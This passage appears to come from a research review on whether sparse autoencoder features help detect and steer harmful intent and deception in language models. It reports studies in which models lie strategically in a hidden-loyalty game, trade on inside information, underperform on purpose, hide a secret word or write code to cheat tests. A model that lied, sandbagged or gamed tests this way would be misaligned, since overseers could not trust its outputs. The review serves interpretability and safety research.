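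One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that a single feature detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature activated most strongly on the English phrase and never on the French one. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this limit.

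Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the dense probe could also combine information from all tokens. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a method that used the whole prompt with one that used a single token.

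*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Its concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, which should favour SAEs, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. For steering, a language model rated how well the output included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The scores below are averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

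| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of by its published label raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the shortfall therefore came from published labels that describe their features badly, not from a lack of suitable features. The feature chosen with examples still scored about 0.02 below the dense probe. The gap may be larger for harder concepts, since these were easy enough to detect that a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

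The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE feature, as one would expect if its direction mainly cancels noise. Choosing the feature that detects best also did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also blame the labels for much of the poor steering. They matched features to the topic tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept only the best-matching pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, features with these labels steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. The result shows that dictionaries contain some features with accurate labels and the expected effect on behaviour, but an operator who needs a particular concept, such as harmful intent, may not find it among them.

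*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested lie detection by training the same types of probe on activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and on the SAE features computed from those activations. On four sets of lies unlike the training data, logistic probes averaged an AUROC of 0.50 with activations and 0.48 with features. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so they are little help in deciding which input is better.

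In a more informative comparison, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on one half of each test set and evaluated them on the other, using activations from a follow-up question about deception. The probes averaged 0.77 with either input. Those trained on SAE features could use all 131,072 of them, so the result agrees with DeepMind's finding that an SAE loses little on familiar data. It doesn't show how well a probe with only a few features would detect lies.

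### How a dictionary can lose a concept

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error, h = ĥ + e. A probe with weights w reads

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

and a probe that receives only the reconstruction lacks the last term. SAE training makes e short on average, but it does not take into account which directions matter for detecting harm. Suppose the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests carries 0.5 per cent of the variance in the activations. A dictionary could then explain 99.5 per cent of the variance and miss this direction completely. DeepMind's loss of 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution is the most direct evidence that Gemma Scope drops something relevant to harmful intent.

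A dictionary may also lack the right entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four types of SAE with exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

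The rarity of harmful requests in ordinary text could explain why Gemma Scope has no good feature for them. The improvement from further training on chat data fits this explanation. However, when the DeepMind team added the harmful prompts themselves to that data, it made no significant difference. Rarity is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although the team warned that noise in SAE training could hide an effect.

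Standard benchmarks may not reveal missing features. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on real activations but kept parts of each dictionary at or near random values. In one version, every direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Such dictionaries scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

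Absorption is a subtler fault, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model represents harmful requests along a unit vector g and adds a perpendicular unit vector s when the request concerns fraud, so that the activation for a fraud request is g + s. Suppose also that the sparsity penalty is λ per unit of feature strength. Separate features for g and s would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A merged feature along (g + s)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the general feature for harm is inactive on fraud.

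A dense probe along g still detects the fraud request, because g·(g + s) = 1. A sparse probe detects the request only if it includes the merged feature, and it will probably omit that feature if its training data contain no fraud. Splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features, has a similar effect. Merging and splitting would both produce the pattern DeepMind found, in which sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar requests and worse on new ones. The "living room" feature is a documented example of a feature that is too narrow, because it covers the concept only in English.

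*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with an ellipsis during SAE training, to reduce absorption by breaking up words that usually occur together. In the sparsest dictionaries, scores on an absorption benchmark improved by 2.4 points for a small Pythia model and 3.8 points for Gemma 2 2B. On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, AUROC rose by 1.5 and 2.4 points, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Absorption may account for part of the gap, though masking could also have helped in some other way.

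Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do recur contain most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect, and together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run.

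This instability is a bigger problem for naming the model's concepts than for detecting them. If two dictionaries divide the same region differently, a dense probe may work equally well on either reconstruction. But a sparse probe might need three features from one dictionary and ten from the other, and we would have no reason to think one division matches the model's own concepts better than the other does.

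Delisle and Tan (November 2026) trace some of the instability to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, these put 99.9 per cent of the variance in a single direction, so an SAE can get an almost perfect reconstruction score by capturing that direction alone. Their SAEs for this model explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance in all other directions.

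Top-k SAEs do not penalise how strongly features activate, so many combinations of features can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, and each training run learns a different combination. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, at least 73 per cent of the top 50 features had a match in every affected model.

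Massive activations probably don't explain the DeepMind result. The Gemma 2 models are much less affected, and the error of Gemma Scope dictionaries is nearly the same whether or not one counts the dominant direction. The correction also changed the average accuracy of sparse probes by less than one percentage point in every model Delisle and Tan tested.

### What the gap proves about dictionaries

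Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, argued in an online discussion of the study that such a large gap means the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Nanda reasoned that either harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or the SAEs are poor. Nanda was also pessimistic because SAEs had failed at other practical tasks and had known faults such as absorption, and because most of their successes seemed niche or contrived. The team reduced its basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

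Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed. He replied that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than testing a claim about SAEs.

A simple calculation supports Marks. Suppose a perfect dictionary contains 100 independent features that each give a little evidence of harmful intent, such as mentions of weapons, secrecy or a victim. Assume for simplicity that their strengths follow normal distributions, and that each feature's average is half a standard deviation higher for harmful requests. A probe that adds up k of them has an AUROC of Φ(0.5√(k/2)):

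| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.9998 |

The dictionary here has no flaws, but a probe with 20 features still does clearly worse than one that uses them all. The DeepMind team listed the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple function of a few basic concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also concedes that even the model's true features might help probes only slightly.

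But Marks's argument doesn't cover the test on reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would reproduce every activation exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstructions would do as well as one on the original activations. The loss DeepMind measured there must therefore come from the SAEs, which supports Nanda's complaint about their quality. The loss doesn't prove that a feature for harmful intent is missing, because the lost information could belong to many concepts that each contribute a little.

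*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a way to distinguish the two explanations. It uses large artificial datasets with known true features, some correlated or hierarchical, and reproduces the poor performance of SAE probes. Poor probing can therefore occur even when the data consist of well-defined features. With these datasets, one could train one sparse probe on the true features and another on the SAE's features. Any difference in performance between them would be attributable to the dictionary, while any gap between the true-feature probe and a dense probe would support Marks's explanation.

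The model's concept may also differ from the human label. A reader in the discussion with Marks imagined that the model represents "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. If the two classes are equally large, this could mean that the concept and the label disagree on 1 per cent of the prompts in each class. A feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would then have an AUROC of only 0.99 against the human labels. A dense probe trained on those labels could reach 0.999, even though the feature would describe the model better.

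The DeepMind data don't rule this out. Single features fell short on the training set, as we would expect if the concepts didn't match. A sparse probe might then use a few more features to make up the difference on familiar prompts but not on new ones. But a mismatch of concepts doesn't explain the loss on reconstructions either.

The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse a request. For a fair comparison, the dense probe would have to be trained on refusals too. If a few features then predicted refusals on new prompts better than the dense probe, that would be good evidence that the dictionary had found a concept the model uses. DeepMind's labels were not based on refusals, so its results don't show whether a few features would do better.

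### Classifiers and explanations

Marks also objected to treating dense probes as a success for interpretability. Someone who uses a probe's score without examining its direction is using an ordinary classifier. Marks argued that if that classifier beats an SAE, the main lesson is that the task needed less interpretability than people thought.

An operator who only wants an alarm doesn't need the classification, and probes take very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes withstood jailbreaks about as well as separately fine-tuned classifiers on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its example, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly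 21,000 times as many.

Even so, the operator needs to know what the probe responds to. A probe that had learned to detect question marks could have scored well on DeepMind's original validation data and failed in use.

Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability is to have a person use SAEs to inspect the features a classifier relies on and remove those that should be irrelevant. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that inferred people's professions from their biographies, partly by using gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the result less impressive.

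Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind with a language model as the judge. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task and marked down any that looked accidental. Using only the top feature instead of all eight raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. Both gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from familiar to shifted data. Removing accidental features can't help much if the relevant ones fail on new text, as the "living room" feature did in French.

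### Finding what nobody labelled

Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. The question-mark feature is one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two more. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts tended to end in a space.

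The other example came from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was often active on ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the language models' labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. The regression had been trained on the faulty labels, which the SAE's training did not use.

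Dense probes could also expose both faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of other writing and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had searchable descriptions. It can also reveal several accidental differences at once, while a single probe direction tends to show only the strongest. The SAE would have both advantages even if its features were not the model's true concepts.

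SAE features also help when there are no examples of the harm to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching from activations to SAE features raised the mean AUROC of one such method from 0.692 to 0.806 in models with at least 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to different kinds of text activating different small sets of features, which makes unusual combinations easier to recognise. It does not conclude that SAE features are a good representation in general. With an AUROC of 0.806, the detector is better suited to choosing texts for human review than to blocking requests automatically.

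## Truth and deception features tested by ablation and steering

A dictionary feature can correlate with truth or deception and still have little influence on what a model says. Ablation and steering tests of this influence have given conflicting results. In one model, the features closest to an accurate truth probe had a small effect on the answers. In another, changing more than 100 features related to deception did not stop the model from lying in a game. However, a different team found that features from the same dictionary affect how truthfully the model answers ordinary questions.

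### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a probe, a dictionary and ablation to the same activations. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and told it to be deceptive and assess each one incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". They used the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 20, the layer the DeepMind team had probed for harmful intent.

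Tiwari and colleagues' probe uses a direction w found with a method by Bürger and colleagues, which separates the truth of a statement from whether it contains the word "not". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, although the model was instructed to lie. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic probes but did not decompose them, because the features with the largest weights depended on the training penalty. Only about 4 of the top 30 features were the same with no penalty as with the strongest penalty they tried.

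An SAE approximates the activation as a sum of features, so the probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₘ(w·dₘ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary by the absolute value of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe's direction w. They also ranked the features by how strongly each one affects M, the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". For this ranking, they took the slope of M with respect to the feature's strength fᵢ, which measures how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change M, and averaged its absolute value over the statements.

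The two rankings had little in common. Their rank correlation was 0.10, and they shared 12 of their top 100 features, though that is still about 20 times the overlap expected by chance.

They then ablated sets of 16 features, subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation for each feature, and counted how many answers flipped. The shared features in the table rank high on both lists. Another set came from a small optimisation that reproduces the probe's reading with as few features as possible, which favours features that are both aligned with the probe and strongly active.

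| Ablation | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | removed entirely |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the steepest slopes | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips are changed answers and not garbled text.

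The random features are a weak control because nearly all of a dictionary's features are inactive on any one statement, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. A dictionary of random directions would be a stricter control, since *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites evidence that random features can match trained ones even in causal editing. Comparing the shared features with the most aligned ones is more informative. Ablating the most aligned features removed 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, against 5.7 per cent for the shared ones, yet flipped only half as many answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The gap shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. With 28 features per set, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and features that ranked high only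 for the probe flipped 8.5 per cent.

### Why the direction matters more than its closest features

Alignment does not measure a feature's strength. A feature that points exactly along w but is inactive on these statements adds nothing to the probe's reading. Choosing features by both strength and alignment raised the flip rate from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent and replaced all but 3 of the 16 features. This selection used no information about the model's output. The probe therefore leads to influential features when strength is included, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion to rankings based on alignment alone.

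The ranking by slope has a different weakness. The slope measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the feature completely.

Ablating a feature also removes parts of the activation that the probe does not measure. Suppose the probe direction is w = (1, 0) and the model's preference for "True" is r·h, where h is the activation and r = (0.5, 1) describes how the later layers respond to it. Feature A has direction (1, 0) and strength 0.5. Feature B has direction (0.28, 0.96) and strength 1. Their sum is h = (0.78, 0.96), so the probe's output is 0.78 and the preference for "True" is 1.35.

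| Ablation | Fall in the probe's reading | Fall in the preference for "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction w | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Feature A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Feature B | 0.28 | 1.10 |

Feature A aligns perfectly with the probe but has little effect on the answer. Feature B affects the answer most, even more than the whole direction does, because most of B is perpendicular to w and the later layers respond strongly to that perpendicular part.

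Something similar probably happened in Gemma. The 16 shared features flipped two thirds as many answers as the whole direction, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the direction's causal effect is concentrated in them. But ablating these features changed the probe's reading by only 5 per cent, so most of their influence probably came from parts of the activation the probe does not read. With 54 shared features, the flip rate reached 27 per cent, above the 18.1 per cent for the whole direction. It peaked at 31 per cent with 96 features and fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the lowest-ranked features push the answer the other way.

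One could test this by splitting each shared feature into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it, then ablating the two parts separately. If ablating only the perpendicular parts flipped most of the answers, the shared features would affect the model's answers for reasons largely unrelated to the probe.

### Flipped answers were not more honest

The model was instructed to answer incorrectly. Before any ablation, it answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so about 74 of the 90 changes made a correct answer wrong and about 16 made a wrong answer correct. The ablation therefore made the model follow its instructions slightly better.

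These features most likely favour the answer "True" regardless of the facts. Removing them then changes some answers from "True" to "False", which corrects the model on false statements and makes it wrong on true ones. The flip rate alone could be mistaken for evidence that the features control honesty. The effect also depended on the subject and the wording. In a balanced sample, ablation flipped 19 per cent of answers to plain statements about inventors and none about classes of animals. With negated statements, it flipped none of the answers about inventors and 14 per cent of those about classes of animals.

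The study covers one main task with one model, layer and dictionary. It shows that a feature's alignment with a probe can be a poor guide to its influence, but not how often this happens. Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a second probe, in Qwen3 8B, that detects code written to cheat its tests, and the method failed at an earlier stage. The SAE's reconstruction contained only 26 per cent of the probe's signal, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 features flipped 32.7 per cent of the probe's predictions when the probe was applied to the reconstruction, but 2.1 per cent when it was applied to the real activation. The features described this probe poorly, so ablating them could show little about whether the model used what the probe detects.

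### Features that respond to an instruction to lie

Another way to find deception features is to compare a model told to lie with the same model told to be honest. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, did this with the true-or-false task that Tiwari and colleagues later reused. The instruction to lie lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements from 97 to 10 per cent, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 98 to 16 per cent. On negated statements Gemma's accuracy fell only to 44 per cent, so it often failed to lie.

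Long and colleagues averaged the strength of every SAE feature under each instruction. In Llama, the averages for lying and honesty diverged most between layers 10 and 16, while those for honesty and a neutral instruction stayed close throughout. A few features were active almost only under one instruction, such as one in layer 16 for the honest instruction and one in layer 32 for the deceptive one.

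Long and colleagues describe these features as a compact "honesty subspace" that could help with lie detection and model editing. They did not ablate the features or steer along them, so they have no evidence for the editing claim. The evidence for detection is also incomplete, because the deceptive prompt calls the model "dishonest" and asks it to assess the statement "incorrectly", and neither word appears in the other prompts. A feature could respond to these words, or to any request to reverse an answer. One could check by using the same words in a prompt that asks for the truth, such as "A dishonest assistant would assess this incorrectly. Assess it correctly."

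The same problem has come up with features for reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues of SAE features chosen because they respond differently to text with and without reasoning. Many of these features tracked words typical of text with reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

### Deception features that stayed silent

Deployed models are seldom told to lie, and a lie may not mention lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) elicited such lies with a game modelled on *Secret Hitler*, a board game about hidden political loyalties. The model reads a transcript of five rounds in which it is secretly the leader of the Fascists. In the sixth round, other players demand to know its side. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game, and the rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them. All 38 models that the team counted lied at least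 once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues looked up Gemma Scope features for Gemma 2 with labels that suggest dishonesty. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the model's lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

They tested steering in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. To avoid political associations, they replaced the factions with snails and slugs. They tuned over 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment between −1 and +1, the ends of the scale. The model, secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Turning the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" up or down made no difference. Turning down a feature for bananas did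 stop the model from mentioning them, which showed that the steering tool worked.

An appendix lists some exceptions. Turning down three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent. Turning up the feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up the one labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The features therefore influenced lying somewhat, but not in a way that would help an operator prevent it.

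DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran only 2 to 30 games per model and do not report how many trials they ran for each steered feature. If steering a feature reduced the lying rate from 100 to 70 per cent, the model would still lie in most single trials, so a quick test of 100 features can easily miss moderate effects. They also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", which makes lying a legitimate move in the game. A deception feature could be inactive for that reason and still respond when a model misleads its own user. They tested feature activity in Gemma and steering in Llama, so they do not show that the features they steered were inactive during the lies.

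They had more success with an insider trading test. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts in which it could trade illegally on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade or refused. When they plotted the SAE activations without using any labels, the two groups formed visible clusters. They conclude that features may carry a useful signal in aggregate even when their labels fail.

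That comparison changes the task as well as the method. The insider-trading groups differ in whether the model makes a trade, not in whether it lies. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that executes a trade contains text about trading, so the clusters may reflect the topic and format. A fair comparison would use unlabelled activations to separate lies from honest answers in the Secret Agenda game, and test the result on games that weren't used to choose the features.

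### What an automatic label describes

A language model usually writes a feature's label from passages that activate the feature. To score the label, a language model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

This procedure describes the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. A feature that is active on novels about betrayal can get a perfect score with the label "deception and betrayal" and still be inactive when the model falsely claims to be a snail. The label is accurate, but someone searching for the model's own lies will probably misread it. Other labels are too broad, like the "living room" label, which omitted that the feature works only in English.

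Labels can also suggest finer distinctions than anyone has tested. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* notes that the dictionary often has separate features for precise types of behaviour, but that Goodfire had not yet verified that their effects differ.

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* tested 15 of these features in a model instructed to perform badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The instructions lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with some features related to evaluation or hidden ability restored part of the lost accuracy, as their labels would suggest. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also did, while one for emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. The paper did not test a random direction for comparison, so the recovered accuracy could be a general effect of disturbing the model's activations.

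Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured the link between good labels and good steering on a larger scale. They trained 90 dictionaries on three models and gave each one an interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of dictionaries has the same order in both, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if there is no relation. Tau was 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

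Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by about 52 per cent over the best earlier way of choosing features, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show that a well-labelled feature steers badly. They do suggest that features for controlling behaviour should be selected by their measured effect on the output.

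### Contrary results

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* that deception features from the same Goodfire dictionary do affect truthfulness. They steered the model with features for deception and role-play, one of which has the same label as the "tactical deception" feature that failed in the Secret Agenda game. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model judged 44 per cent of the answers truthful when the features were turned down and 20 per cent when they were turned up. The difference was in the same direction in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

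An effect this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Berg and colleagues do not report a score without steering, so the difference may come only from turning the features up and making the model less truthful, not from any improvement when they were turned down. They also do not report a test with unrelated features, which can also reduce accuracy. In Goodfire's own demonstration, turning up a feature that makes the model talk like a pirate made its facts about the Andromeda galaxy less accurate, and many were wrong at a strength of 1. TruthfulQA also can't separate lies from mistakes, because a model may repeat a misconception that it has learned as fact.

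The features affected the model's claims about itself as well as its factual answers. After a prompt told it to focus on its own attention, the model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of trials with the features turned down and 16 per cent with them turned up. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features govern honesty in general, but the result could also occur if the features change the persona or style in which the model answers.

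The results on TruthfulQA and the Secret Agenda game may both be correct. Going from 20 to 44 per cent truthful answers raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by about 1.1. If the same steering lowered the log-odds of lying by 1.1 in a game where the model lies 99 per cent of the time, it would still lie about 97 per cent of the time. An average over 817 questions can reveal an effect that a few games would miss. Berg and colleagues also combined two to four features and stayed within ±0.6, while DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly describe single features at ±1. Such differences can matter. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* cites a study of Llama 3.1 in which the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

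Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report an even stronger effect in Qwen3 4B. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The prompt gave the model a secret word and said to keep it hidden, and a user then asked for the word. Turning down ten transcoder features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept the word secret.

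This result is weaker evidence about deception than it seems. A model can keep a secret on request without saying anything false, and the two most influential features were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Lim and colleagues had also selected features by whether steering them flipped the model's answer, so the selection partly accounts for the strong effect. The ten features also do not simply control secrecy. Turning them up made the model hide the word in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it.

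### Wrong label, missing feature or no single mechanism

The failure in the Secret Agenda game has at least three possible explanations. The dictionary may contain a feature for this kind of lie under a misleading label, or it may lack such a feature. Or the model may have no single mechanism for lying that one feature could capture.

There is some evidence that the feature labels are misleading. In AxBench, features chosen with labelled examples detected concepts much better than features chosen by their published labels. In the game, a feature supposedly for linking words produced confessions, while features with "deception" in their labels did not. To test this explanation, a researcher could collect lies and honest answers from the same game, find the features that best separate them, and ablate those features in new games. If lying became less common and the text stayed coherent, the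 labels were misleading.

The dictionary may also lack a feature for strategic lying. Goodfire trained it only on conversations from the internet, in which strategic lies by a model may be rare. Before releasing it, the company removed about 3.5 per cent of the features because they were inactive or harmful, although the harmful ones mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crime. If a probe separates lies from honest answers on the original activations but fails on the SAE's reconstructions, the dictionary has lost the information. If the probe works on both, the dictionary has kept the information, though possibly spread over many features.

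The claim that no such mechanism exists is the hardest to defend in its strongest form, because steering without a dictionary can sharply reduce lying. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with a fact and an incentive to hide it, then steered against the difference of means between deceptive and honest cases in layers 19 to 32. Steering made 97 per cent of fabricated answers honest when the direction came from cases where the model was instructed to deceive, and 86 per cent when it came from cases where the model deceived without instructions.

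Random directions of the same length turned 35 per cent of the fabricated answers honest, so many of these lies were easy to disrupt. A study without this control could have mistaken the effect of any disturbance for evidence of a deception mechanism. The true directions still did far better. The sample was small because the model rarely fabricated answers without steering. The percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios.

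Luikham obtained the best steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.60. Probes worked much better on the answer tokens, but those tokens gave less effective steering directions. A team that searched for deception features only where probes detect deception well could therefore miss the best place to intervene.

The two fabrication directions from the last prompt token were also almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.05 in layer 35, yet both suppressed fabrication. If they are also nearly perpendicular in the layers Luikham steered, the model can be steered away from lying in more than one way. Several mechanisms may then contribute to a lie, and ablating a single feature could fail to prevent the lie even if the feature is real, correctly labelled and in use.

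## When interventions mislead or contradict one another

Luikham's random directions made about a third of the fabricated answers honest. A change in behaviour after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed the intended concept. The edit may have changed only part of that concept, or changed other concepts too. It may also have produced the expected output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

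### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang instead use "selectivity" for the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and its accuracy on a control task.) To measure both, Canby, Davies and colleagues train validation probes on separate data and compare the probes' readings before and after the edit.

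Their task is to predict the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". BERT needs the number of "boy", which is singular, and should ignore the number of "keys". An edit can turn singular into plural, which makes it counterfactual, or try to remove grammatical number altogether. Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. The measures are

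completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − δ(after, target)

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(after, uniform)

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

k is the number of values the property can take, "target" is the distribution that puts all probability on the new value, and m is the largest possible distance from the original prediction. Selectivity uses the probe for the other property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

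Suppose that after an edit towards plural, the probe for "boy" gives plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe for "keys" gives plural a probability of 0.7 before the edit and 0.5 after it. Selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or 0.71, and reliability is 0.80. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero if the probe originally gave the target value a probability close to zero.

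Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they tested, and no method was reliable in all layers. Linear edits were more reliable in late layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. Removal was far less reliable than counterfactual editing. Elazar and colleagues used one of the removal methods, repeated projection, for amnesic probing, which is another reason to be cautious about their null results.

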